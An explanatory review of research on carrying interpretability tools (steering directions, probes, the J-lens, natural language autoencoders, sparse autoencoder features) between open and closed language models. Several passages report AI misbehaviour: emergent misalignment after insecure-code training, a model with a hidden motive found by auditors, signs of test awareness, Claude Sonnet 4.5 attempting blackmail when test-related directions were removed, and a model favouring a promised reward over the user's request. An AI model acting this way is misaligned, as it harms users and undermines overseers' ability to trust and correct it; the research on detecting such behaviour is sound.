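Armstrong and colleagues began each map with 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including maths, law and programming. They then added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool works on, such as questions with candidate answers but no indication of which was right.

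| | Ordinary questions only | With task prompts added | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness on ARC, recovery** | 16% | 88% | −150% |
| **Correctness on TruthfulQA, recovery** | 77% | 98% | −6% |
| **Refusal of harmless requests, recovery** | 54% | 102% | 1% |
| **Sentiment probe, accuracy (target's own: 89.5%)** | 81.7% | 89.6% | 52.2% |

The prompts used to fit the map can determine whether a transferred direction has any visible effect on a particular request. Armstrong and colleagues applied a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and asked it to name three jobs related to programming. The direction had no visible effect when they had fitted the map on ordinary questions. When they included task prompts in the fitting, the same direction made Llama answer "I can't help with that information."

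The uncertainty interval for the 102% runs from 99% to 106%, so that figure doesn't show that imported directions are better than native ones. It also covers only one steering strength for each target. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%.

The ordinary map did better on ARC than its 16% recovery suggests. The models already answer more than half of the ARC questions correctly without help, and a random direction does far worse than that, so an imported direction has to beat a random one by a wide margin before its recovery reaches zero. The ordinary map closes roughly two thirds of the gap between the random and native directions on ARC, and a little over three quarters on TruthfulQA. It was still of no practical use on ARC, since the interval for its 16% recovery includes zero.

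### What the map has to cover

The map's 5,400 ordinary training questions already included 600 science questions from ARC. But these prompts contained no answers, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a map can transfer a tool only if its training prompts produce activations that vary along that tool's direction, a condition they call coverage.

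In the tiny models, suppose every training prompt gives activations in A that differ only in the first coordinate. Regression can then learn how that coordinate maps to B, but not how the second one does. If we ignore the penalty, the learned map drops the second coordinate and sends the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.6) in B. The correct answer is (−0.8, 0.6), so the imported direction is about 53 degrees off. A direction of (0, 1) would map to zero. Adding prompts that vary in the second coordinate would fix both errors, whether or not the prompts are labeled.

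The coverage score measures how much of a direction survives this process:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

S keeps the parts of δ along which the training prompts vary a lot and shrinks the rest. The score is 1 if the whole direction survives and 0 if none of it does. It is 0.6 in the example. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly on these prompts, the expected angle θ between the imported and native directions satisfies

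sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The factor κ depends on how the true correspondence between the models stretches the direction. For a pure rotation, κ is 1 and the example reaches the limit exactly, since sin 53° is about 0.8. If κ is large, the formula guarantees little.

The scores fit the theory fairly well. Across thousands of runs, coverage had a rank correlation with recovery of about 0.7 for the refusal and correctness directions and 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Recovery averaged 99% in refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95, and 4% in those with coverage below 0.8. A map fitted only on school maths problems transferred almost nothing.

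The score can't be used to compare tools, because the ordinary map had similar scores for ARC (0.58) and TruthfulQA (0.64) but very different recoveries. It also can't predict which pair of refusal models will do well with a given map, since κ differs from pair to pair. To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues replaced some of the target's activations with the map's predictions and measured how much the target's next-word probabilities changed. Picking the source that changed them least raised average refusal recovery with the ordinary map from 54% to 67%.

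Coverage also explains an earlier negative result, in which maps fitted on one subject failed on others. Armstrong and colleagues reproduced the failure, and it went away once they included every subject in the map's training data. So two models can have similar geometry even when a particular map between them doesn't work for a particular tool.

### Carrying a tool or building a new one

For refusal, adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to recover 102% on average, though the weakest of 500 runs recovered only 44%. But anyone who has those 32 prompts, and knows which are harmful, can build a refusal direction in the target without a source model. Armstrong and colleagues built one this way, and it recovered 97%. Transferring the direction therefore shows that the two models have a similar mechanism, but it doesn't save any work.

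Transferring the correctness direction from one model to another helps more. The most prominent direction in the target's unlabelled ARC activations was worse than useless for choosing answers, while the imported direction recovered 88%. But a direction the researchers built in the target from 25 labelled science questions, which take an afternoon at most to label, did about as well, and one built from 50 did better.

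A developer would save more if the labels were expensive, as expert judgments about weapons research might be. It would still want some labelled examples to check that an imported tool worked. Armstrong and colleagues used the target's labels to evaluate the transfer, but not to perform it. A developer with no labels would have to rely on the coverage score, which can indicate a bad map but can't confirm that an individual tool is sound.

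### A failure of the random controls

The results in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) are much less encouraging. Syed studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code may start to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. He trained four small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code.

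The symptom Syed counted was out-of-place code in answers to 115 prompts. For each model, Syed computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activations before this training from the average after it. Subtracting that direction while the model ran reduced the symptom. In Llama, the number of answers with out-of-place code fell from 83 to 32. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect in Llama, Qwen and Ministral, but the result for Gemma was borderline.

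Syed then used ridge regression to carry each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the number of affected answers substantially, by between 13 and 46. The largest drop came from carrying Qwen's direction into Llama, where the count fell from 79 to 33. Three of the six came from Gemma, and none of the directions carried into Gemma worked.

All six carried directions failed the test against a random vector, and five also failed against a vector at a right angle to the carried one. A direction failed if the control had at least half its effect, so a failure doesn't always mean the control worked equally well. But Syed describes the effects as comparable and concludes that the carried directions act as a general disturbance. A developer that used one to correct a model might damage unrelated abilities.

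Directions transferred from one model to another were better at detecting misalignment than at correcting it. Gemma's direction separated normal from misaligned activations with 87% accuracy in Llama and 90% in Ministral. Syed therefore considers it feasible to use one model's direction to screen another model for misalignment, but not to correct that model.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that might matter.

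| | Armstrong and colleagues | Syed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Refusal, correctness and sentiment | Misalignment produced by extra training |
| **Model size** | 1 billion to 72 billion parameters | 1 billion to 3 billion |
| **Layer** | Halfway or three quarters of the way through | Last |
| **Prompts behind the map** | 5,400 ordinary questions, with or without task prompts | 115 |
| **Random vectors** | At most 1% of the native refusal effect | At least half the effect of each working direction |

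Model size is the least convincing explanation. The larger study includes the original versions of three of Syed's four models, before the insecure-code training. The two smallest models in that study, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect as targets. A refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B also worked in Llama-3.1-70B. Size mattered more for ARC, where the two smallest models were unreliable sources.

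Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Agarwal in which steering across architectures worked for most concepts but got worse in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. The effects in that paper were small. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), directions carried over from another model had the intended effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between the first two figures wasn't statistically significant.

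The choice of layer is a more plausible reason. Syed used the last layer, and Armstrong and colleagues found that the models' activations agree less in later layers. A map fitted on all nine domains explained 62% of the variation in the target model's activations a quarter of the way through its layers, but only 34% at the last layer.

The data used to fit the map probably matter most. A map fitted on 115 prompts can capture at most 114 independent directions in a space with well over a thousand dimensions. Syed's tool also measures how a model's activations change when its training changes. Prompts chosen to differ in subject may barely vary along the direction of that change, and the map would then cover it poorly.

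The length of the random vectors could explain why they worked so well. They hardly affected Llama when Syed matched their length to that of Llama's own direction, but had large effects when matched to directions carried from Qwen or Gemma. The carried directions may have been longer. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every direction and basing the strength on what the target's own direction required.

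Finally, the tools capture different things. Developers train all these models to refuse harmful requests, and every language model's training data includes many positive and negative reviews. Misalignment from brief training on insecure code might be represented less uniformly across models. Transferring Syed's direction at a middle layer, using a map fitted on activations from both normal and misaligned models, would help to separate these explanations. Until someone tests this, the two studies together suggest that transfer can work very well, but that a random control is needed to show that it has.

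### Probes transfer more reliably than steering directions

The directions Syed carried from one model to another could detect misalignment better than they could correct it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the same two uses of directions for other concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and found a similar pattern.

Even within one model, the best probe was not the best direction for steering. The best truthfulness probes ranked a true answer above a false one at least 96% of the time. But steering with them changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A good probe discounts dimensions in which statements vary for reasons unrelated to truth, which can turn it away from the direction that changes the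 model's behaviour.

The two uses also require different translations. A steering direction is a movement in the source's space, so researchers send it forward through the map from A to B. A probe is a rule for scoring activations. To apply A's probe in B, they have to convert B's activations into A's coordinates and score them there:

score = w · (M_B→A h_B) = (M_B→Aᵀ w) · h_B

Here w is A's probe and h_B is B's list of activations. The constant part of the map doesn't affect the ranking, so the probe to use in B is M_B→Aᵀw, which comes from the reverse map. The forward map gives the same vector if the two spaces differ only by a rotation, but otherwise the choice of map can matter a great deal. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma with the forward map were close to useless.

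With the correct translation, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of models and concepts. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would score better just because it was applied more strongly.

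The gap between probes and steering may be smaller than it looks. A nearly perfect probe can lose much of its ability to separate the classes with little change in its ranking score. On a scale that corrects for this, probes carried to another model kept 65% to 79% of that ability and beat steering in nine of the 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

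Sadeghi and Becker built their maps only from neutral Wikipedia sentences, and the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts poorly. If the coverage account is right, adding texts about truthfulness and sentiment when building the maps should remove some of the loss in steering. Sadeghi and Becker also say the maps may cause part of that loss, but they didn't test whether adding such texts reduces it.

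### Describing a direction by reference prompts

Fitting a map between two models requires activations from both at once. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) presents a way to transfer a direction between models without this requirement. Kim and Han chose 300 prompts, called anchors, and described each direction by its cosine similarity to the model's activations on each anchor. The description is always a list of 300 numbers, regardless of the model's width.

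To rebuild the direction in another model, researchers run the anchors through that model and add up the resulting activations, weighting each by the original direction's cosine with the same anchor in the first model. In the tiny models, with "cat" and "car" as anchors, A's direction from "cat" to "car" has cosines of −0.71 and 0.71. Applying these weights to B's activations gives −0.71 × (0, 1) + 0.71 × (−1, 0) = (−0.71, −0.71), which points the same way as B's own direction from "cat" to "car". The full method first subtracts each model's average anchor activation.

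Kim and Han tested ten properties, including refusal, sentiment and mathematical reasoning, in Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma models. They held out one model at a time and trained detectors on anchor descriptions from the other four. For steering, they averaged those four models' directions for each property.

Detection worked well in every family except Gemma. The detectors identified which of the ten properties a prompt involved 83% of the time in the other four families but only 16% of the time in Gemma, where guessing would give 10%. Armstrong and colleagues' study, which included the same Gemma-2-9B model, did not find Gemma resistant to transfer, so the problem may be the use of cosines instead of a fitted map. Sadeghi and Becker found that much of the length of a newer Gemma model's sentiment direction had little to do with sentiment, and such irrelevant components could easily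 dominate a cosine.

Imported directions steered the target model less well than its own directions did. In Mistral, moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one along the imported direction raised the share of safe responses to test requests from 64% to 86%. Mistral's own direction raised it from 58% to 89%, and a random one from 79% to 82%. For sentiment and emotion, the imported direction had a little under half the effect of the native one. The random control makes these results more persuasive than a change in behaviour alone.

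The choice of anchors may have helped. Eighty of the 300 came from safety tests and others from film reviews and collections of toxic comments, so the anchors covered much of the subject matter that the tools worked on. Kim and Han got almost the same detection results in Mistral with only 75 anchors, drawn from the same sources.

### Carrying tools into and out of closed models

All of these transfers were between open-weight models, so any conclusion about closed models is an inference. Transferring a tool to a model requires access to that model's activations, as Armstrong and colleagues note, so the developer of a closed model has an advantage over everyone else.

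Suppose academics publish a useful direction in Llama's activations. Anthropic can download Llama, run the same prompts through Llama and Claude, fit a map between the two models' activations, and use it to translate the direction into Claude. If Anthropic knows what the direction is for, it can choose prompts that cover that use.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a direction from Claude as a list of numbers. The academics can run any prompt through Llama, but they can't see Claude's activations on it, so they have no paired activations for fitting a map between the two models. Without a map, the list is almost no help in finding where to look in Llama. They could use it if Anthropic also released Claude's activations on a set of published prompts, because they could run the same prompts through Llama and fit the map.

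The developer might not have to release much. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues did about as well with 512 task prompts alone as with the full set. For a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for those prompts at one layer would be about two million numbers. But raw activations reveal the model's width, and a developer may not want to disclose even that.

Kim and Han's method might avoid the problem. Anthropic could run the 300 anchors through Claude privately and publish only the direction's cosine with each one. Outsiders would need activations only from their own model. The cosines still contain information from paired prompts, but far less than raw activations do, and the developer chooses which directions to describe. The method might work badly if Claude resembles Gemma.

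Either kind of release would help outsiders study and steer open models. It wouldn't let them use the direction on Claude itself.

Outsiders can also try to explain a closed model by studying an open one that behaves similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The researchers deleted parts of the input to measure which parts had produced each answer. Models agreed considerably more on the answers than on which parts of the input had produced them. This gap narrowed once the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed on questions that the two models being compared both got right. Internal signals such as attention patterns were very similar across models but only weakly predicted which parts of the input mattered. Outsiders often want to know why a closed model makes a mistake, and an open model is therefore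 risky evidence for that purpose.

The developer has a further advantage when moving tools between its own successive models. Armstrong and colleagues moved the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools between base models and versions trained to follow instructions, and recovered 93% to 101% when the map included task prompts. Sometimes a developer may not need a map. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's probe unchanged to the same layer of its successors and reports that it transfers. A probe may therefore keep working on a successor that starts from the same weights.

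The value of the advantage depends on the tool. Outsiders lose little when they can't use Claude's refusal direction, because they can build one in Llama with a few dozen prompts. The developer also saves little by importing Llama's. Both would gain more from transferring a tool that took rare data or expert labels to build, but researchers have mostly tested tools that are easy to build. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoder features, which are among the tools that take the most resources to build, and think these features may need a different kind of map.

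## How have findings moved between closed and open models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several discoveries made inside their closed models, and other researchers have since tried to repeat them in models they can inspect. Four such cases, from 2024 to 2026, test which findings spread to open models. In each case, the outside researchers had a paper, sometimes code, and whatever tools the developer had chosen to build for open models, but not the closed model's activations.

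### The J-lens

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published a paper describing the J-lens, which lists words that a model's activations make it more likely to write. Anthropic had already used the lens when auditing Claude Opus 4.6. It released code for the core methods with the paper. It also released a demonstration on open-weight models with Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Anthropic did not announce the release of Claude's activations or the tables J_ℓ it had computed for Claude.

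The first replication came out with the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from several experts Anthropic invited to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor. He reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure of the paper's finer claims about how this memory is organised, and suspects some of them may not generalise between models.

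Nanda found weaker evidence of two-step reasoning in Qwen than Anthropic had found in Claude. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model that reasons in two steps goes from champagne to France and then from France to Paris. Anthropic found that, in Claude's middle layers, replacing "France" with another country changed the answer much more effectively than replacing "Paris" with another city. If the model instead just combined a vague notion of Frenchness with the fact that the question asks for a capital, the two replacements should work about equally well. They did on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, though he still considers this simpler explanation unlikely.

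Refitting the lens to a new model takes very little compute. Anthropic used 1,000 prompts, but Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to work well. To compute J_ℓ, a researcher runs one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) per prompt for each number in the final layer's list. For a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 passes, which cover about 5.2 million tokens in total, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Each pass yields gradients for all the layers, so the same passes produce every layer's table. A competitor would therefore gain almost nothing by stealing Claude's tables, even if those tables worked on its own model.

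Nanda wants to use the J-lens in auditing Gemini, Google's closed model. He predicts that it will be "moderately useful", mainly for suggesting hypotheses that other methods would then have to confirm. If he uses it, a method that Anthropic developed on Claude will have reached a rival's closed model through an open model, without either company sharing activations with the other.

People with far fewer resources than Anthropic have also used the lens. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, as the model processed the unfinished sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first among the lens's words from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked highest. This repeats Anthropic's observation about Claude, but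 the article only reads Gemma's activations and doesn't repeat the experiment of replacing "spider" with "ant" to see whether the answer changes.

Academics have also studied and applied the tool. Ostrow and Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, find that it favours directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays about the same from one token position to the next, and behaves consistently in different contexts. This accounts for earlier results without assuming that the model has anything like a "global workspace", the theory of consciousness that inspired Anthropic's paper, and they take no position on whether it does. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly. In November, Murphy and Brostow used it to compare 45 open-weight models. None of this work needed Claude, and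 Anthropic can read all of it.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has been much more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that a theory of consciousness based solely on what a system can report is scientifically trivial. Another of his objections concerns replication. Anthropic describes a workspace in the middle layers, between "sensory" layers that take in the text and "motor" layers that prepare the output. According to the newsletter AXR Lab, Hoel points out that Anthropic's released code shows no clear three-part structure when applied to open-weight models.

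AXR Lab notes that Nanda's replication was more positive. The two results are compatible, because Nanda's main conclusions don't depend on sharp boundaries between groups of layers. A model could hold intermediate results in directions that the lens can read, even if those results aren't confined to a distinct band of layers. Earlier comparisons also give reason to doubt the claim about the three parts, since the depth at which models handle a concept varies a good deal between models.

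Nanda also raises a doubt about the blackmail experiment. When Anthropic removed the test-related directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes attempted blackmail. But removing the direction for "fictional" may simply stop the model from writing that word, and the model may then treat the scenario as real because it never wrote that it was fictional. Nanda expects some of the effect to be genuine. Outsiders could run a similar test on Qwen, but only Anthropic can find out how much of the effect in Sonnet 4.5 came from what the model wrote.

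### Natural language autoencoders

Two months earlier, on 7 May 2026, Anthropic had published the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original list of numbers. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

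FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 means every reconstruction is exact.

In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many snippets of text, and the two copies learn to convert activations into such summaries and back, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. The first stage matters because the formula doesn't require the descriptions to make sense. In some early runs that skipped this stage, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising.

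Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case from the audit of Opus 4.6 in which an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The paper also reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, the descriptions showed signs of test awareness, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures, because that requires access to Opus 4.6's activations.

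Anthropic released its NLA training code, along with finished NLAs for several open models, but it didn't release one for Claude. Doing so would have meant releasing something very close to Claude itself, because an NLA's verbaliser is a retrained copy of the whole model and its reconstructor is a copy of the model's earlier layers.

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Many university groups would find that expensive, which makes the finished NLAs valuable to them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a free service on Neuronpedia that runs Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each user can make 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each.

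The release may also benefit Anthropic. Lin and Chanin invite researchers to contribute NLAs for other models, propose improvements to the public code, and devise benchmarks that are hard to game. Anthropic could apply any improvements to Claude.

Auditors often need to examine a fine-tuned version of a model, but an NLA is trained on the activations of only one version. Anthropic left open how well NLAs transfer between versions, and outsiders have since answered that question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer but say they didn't study it carefully. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested it on 12 models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. Verbalisers made for the four original models, used unchanged, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing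 Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had the verbaliser describe how the altered model's activations differed from the original's, and recovered the secret word in most cases. They tested four models from three families and also conclude that NLAs largely generalise to fine-tuned versions.

Other researchers question whether the descriptions reveal how a model processes text. A verbaliser could score well just by working out what text the model was reading and summarising it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Anurin tested the released NLAs by giving one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but the drop in score was equivalent to losing roughly 20% to 60% of what reinforcement learning had added. For an NLA that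 had improved from 0.38 to 0.71, as Gemma's did, that would mean a score of about 0.51 to 0.64. Anurin concludes that these NLAs largely summarise their input, and finds that they rely heavily on made-up quotations.

This experiment is inconclusive, because two models that process a text in similar ways could also use each other's descriptions. The secret-word results suggest that the descriptions contain more than a summary, at least sometimes, since the word never appeared in what the models wrote. But if Gemma's reconstructor can use much of a description of Llama's activations, that much isn't specific to Llama.

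Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows that the description contained enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly explained what the activation does. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that descriptions can be wrong about both the text and the model's reasoning, so its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

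It's hard to judge how far the criticism applies to Claude, because Anurin examined the released NLAs for open models, while Anthropic's best evidence concerns Claude. In one test, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditors found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Outsiders can't repeat this test, though they can build a similar one in an open model.

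Even a result that needed only text was hard to repeat. In a toy experiment, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 answered 42. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this result depends on small details of the prompt and on how the text is sampled, and they apparently couldn't replicate it through the public API. A customer who tried the prompt and got an odd number couldn't tell whether the original result was a fluke.

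### Features from Claude 3 Sonnet

The oldest of the four cases is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers reported training sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The researchers could steer the model by fixing a feature at an unnatural level. When they set the "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its normal maximum and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

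Anthropic published the method, the general findings and many examples of features, but not Claude's weights, so others could not rerun the experiment. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore tried to reproduce the results in Llama 3.1 8B. They justify using a different model by assuming weak universality.

They didn't have to train anything, because other researchers had already made a set of autoencoders called Llama Scope, with one for each of the model's 32 layers and about 32,000 features in each. Neuronpedia hosts these along with sparse autoencoders for many other open models, including several sizes of Qwen and Ai2's OLMo. So by 2026, a small group of philosophers and a specialist in causal inference could check a frontier developer's method without the developer's help or a large computer.

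Ronge and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's basic results in Llama. A feature from layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. Amplifying it changed Llama's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from margaritas and mojitos to coffee. Suppressing it made Llama complete a sentence about a drink grown in Brazil with "100% natural" instead of coffee. As Anthropic had also found, steering worked best in the middle layers.

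They then looked for features that behaved less well and found them easily. A feature from layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as concerning exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded as readily to the exposure of a photograph. A third was supposed to represent Morocco but also responded to other words containing "mor". Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, steering in late layers often did little, and the right steering strength varied by feature.

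Ronge and colleagues also question a reassuring result from Anthropic's later work on 29 features, which found a range of steering strengths within which a model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly fell. They point out that steering a feature with no effect wouldn't lower the scores either. To show that steering works, researchers have to measure whether it produces the intended change as well as whether it causes damage.

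It is less clear how far this applies to Claude. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest autoencoder had about a thousand times as many features as each of Llama's, so it might have separate features for coffee and for words beginning with "coff". The coffin feature also comes from a layer near the end of Llama, where activations have more to do with which piece of text comes next than with meaning, while Anthropic used a middle layer of Claude. And Ronge and colleagues give selected examples without estimating how many features have such problems. They anticipate this objection and argue that a tool for safety-critical work shouldn't have failures that are so easy to find. That standard is fair, but they found the failures in Llama's autoencoders, which gives only a reason to suspect Claude's.

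When a finding from a closed model fails in an open one, outsiders can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or the models differ, and the developer can always reply that its own model is different. If the first model were also open, researchers could return to it and find out.

### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

The fourth case began outside OpenAI. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's fine-tuning API made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, the problem that Syed later studied. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The team found a similar effect in an open Qwen coding model, but they couldn't look inside GPT-4o to find the cause.

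OpenAI, which had access to GPT-4o's internals, published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* in June 2025. The paper used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training that made it misaligned. Several features had become more active. The most important, which OpenAI called a "toxic persona" feature, also responded to text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made them behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good answers was also enough to correct it. OpenAI published these findings but did not release GPT-4o's weights or the autoencoder fitted to them.

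The same month, Soligo, Turner, Nanda and colleagues reported a related result in an open model in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B on different kinds of bad advice, then took a single direction from one misaligned version and removed it from the others, which greatly reduced their misaligned behaviour too. A few weeks later, Anthropic published a method for finding "persona vectors", directions for traits such as sycophancy, and demonstrated it on open Qwen and Llama models. A closed developer that demonstrates a method on open models reveals nothing about its own model, and anyone can check the results.

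These studies all found that a fairly simple change in a model's activations can account for much of the bad behaviour. They don't confirm OpenAI's more specific claim about a persona, because a direction that causes misalignment in Qwen doesn't have to correspond to a type of character. They also don't show that models share a direction that can be transferred between them. When Syed tried to transfer such directions between four small models, random vectors largely matched their effects.

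The work on Qwen was also parallel research more than a spillover from OpenAI. It came out too soon to have built on OpenAI's paper, so the researchers would presumably have found their direction even if OpenAI had published nothing. NLAs have a similar history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method while they were working on theirs, and that two others had proposed something like it in 2023.

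### What became of each part

| Case | Method | Finding | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **J-lens, July 2026** | Published with code. Outsiders have used it on Qwen, Gemma and many other open models | The core claims held in Qwen. Hoel disputes the three-part structure | Anthropic kept Claude's tables. New ones are cheap to compute |
| **NLAs, May 2026** | Published with code. Academics have tested and extended it | Transfer to fine-tuned versions held in open models. Critics doubt that the descriptions explain the model's reasoning | Anthropic kept Claude's NLAs but released others for open models |
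| **Claude 3 Sonnet features, 2024** | Published. Outsiders have trained similar autoencoders on many open models | Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results but found labels and steering unreliable | Anthropic kept the autoencoders |
| **GPT-4o persona features, June 2025** | Published. Researchers on open models used simpler techniques | A single direction also controlled misalignment in Qwen. The "persona" interpretation is less well tested | OpenAI kept the autoencoder |

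In all four cases, the method spread but the artifact for the closed model did not. The findings spread in a less specific form. For instance, outsiders confirmed that Qwen keeps intermediate results in directions the J-lens can read, but not that it handles them at the same depth as Claude or in the same three stages. This is often enough for an academic, who can use the general claim to decide what to look for. A competitor that wants to know exactly how Claude represents a test learns much less.

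### From open models to closed developers

Knowledge has also moved in the other direction. The J-lens itself is an extension of the logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 using GPT-2, a model whose weights OpenAI had released. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The J-lens differs from the logit lens only in that it first multiplies h by J_ℓ. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* explains that this correction comes from the model's gradients, while the tuned lens, which also builds on the logit lens, learns its correction from data.

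Anthropic developed the J-lens by improving an older public tool, the logit lens, and then tested it much more thoroughly than anyone had before. According to AXR Lab, Hoel quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that the logit lens captures "much of the workspace-like structure". Nanda writes in a commentary that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single token were only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests. Most of the improvement came from including words that the model might write later. In the spider example on Gemma, the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, about five layers later than the J-lens.

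The second example is a method for asking questions about activations. Pan and colleagues, working with an open Llama model, created training data that pairs activations with questions whose answers are known. For instance, if a hidden instruction tells a model to discuss quantum paradoxes, the researchers know the correct answer to a question about how it will respond. Karvonen and colleagues extended the approach in open models, first training the question-answering model to recover the text that came just before an activation. They called the result an activation oracle.

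Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied both ideas to Claude Opus 4.6. They took verbalisers from different stages of NLA training, trained them further on Pan and colleagues' data, and compared them with models that had first learned to recover preceding text. Every version that started from an NLA did better than a model with no such preparation. But although Anthropic had the frontier model and the larger training budget, the simpler preparation from open-model research often worked as well as Anthropic's own method on this task, and it took fewer resources. The researchers conclude that an NLA isn't currently the most practical starting point for an oracle.

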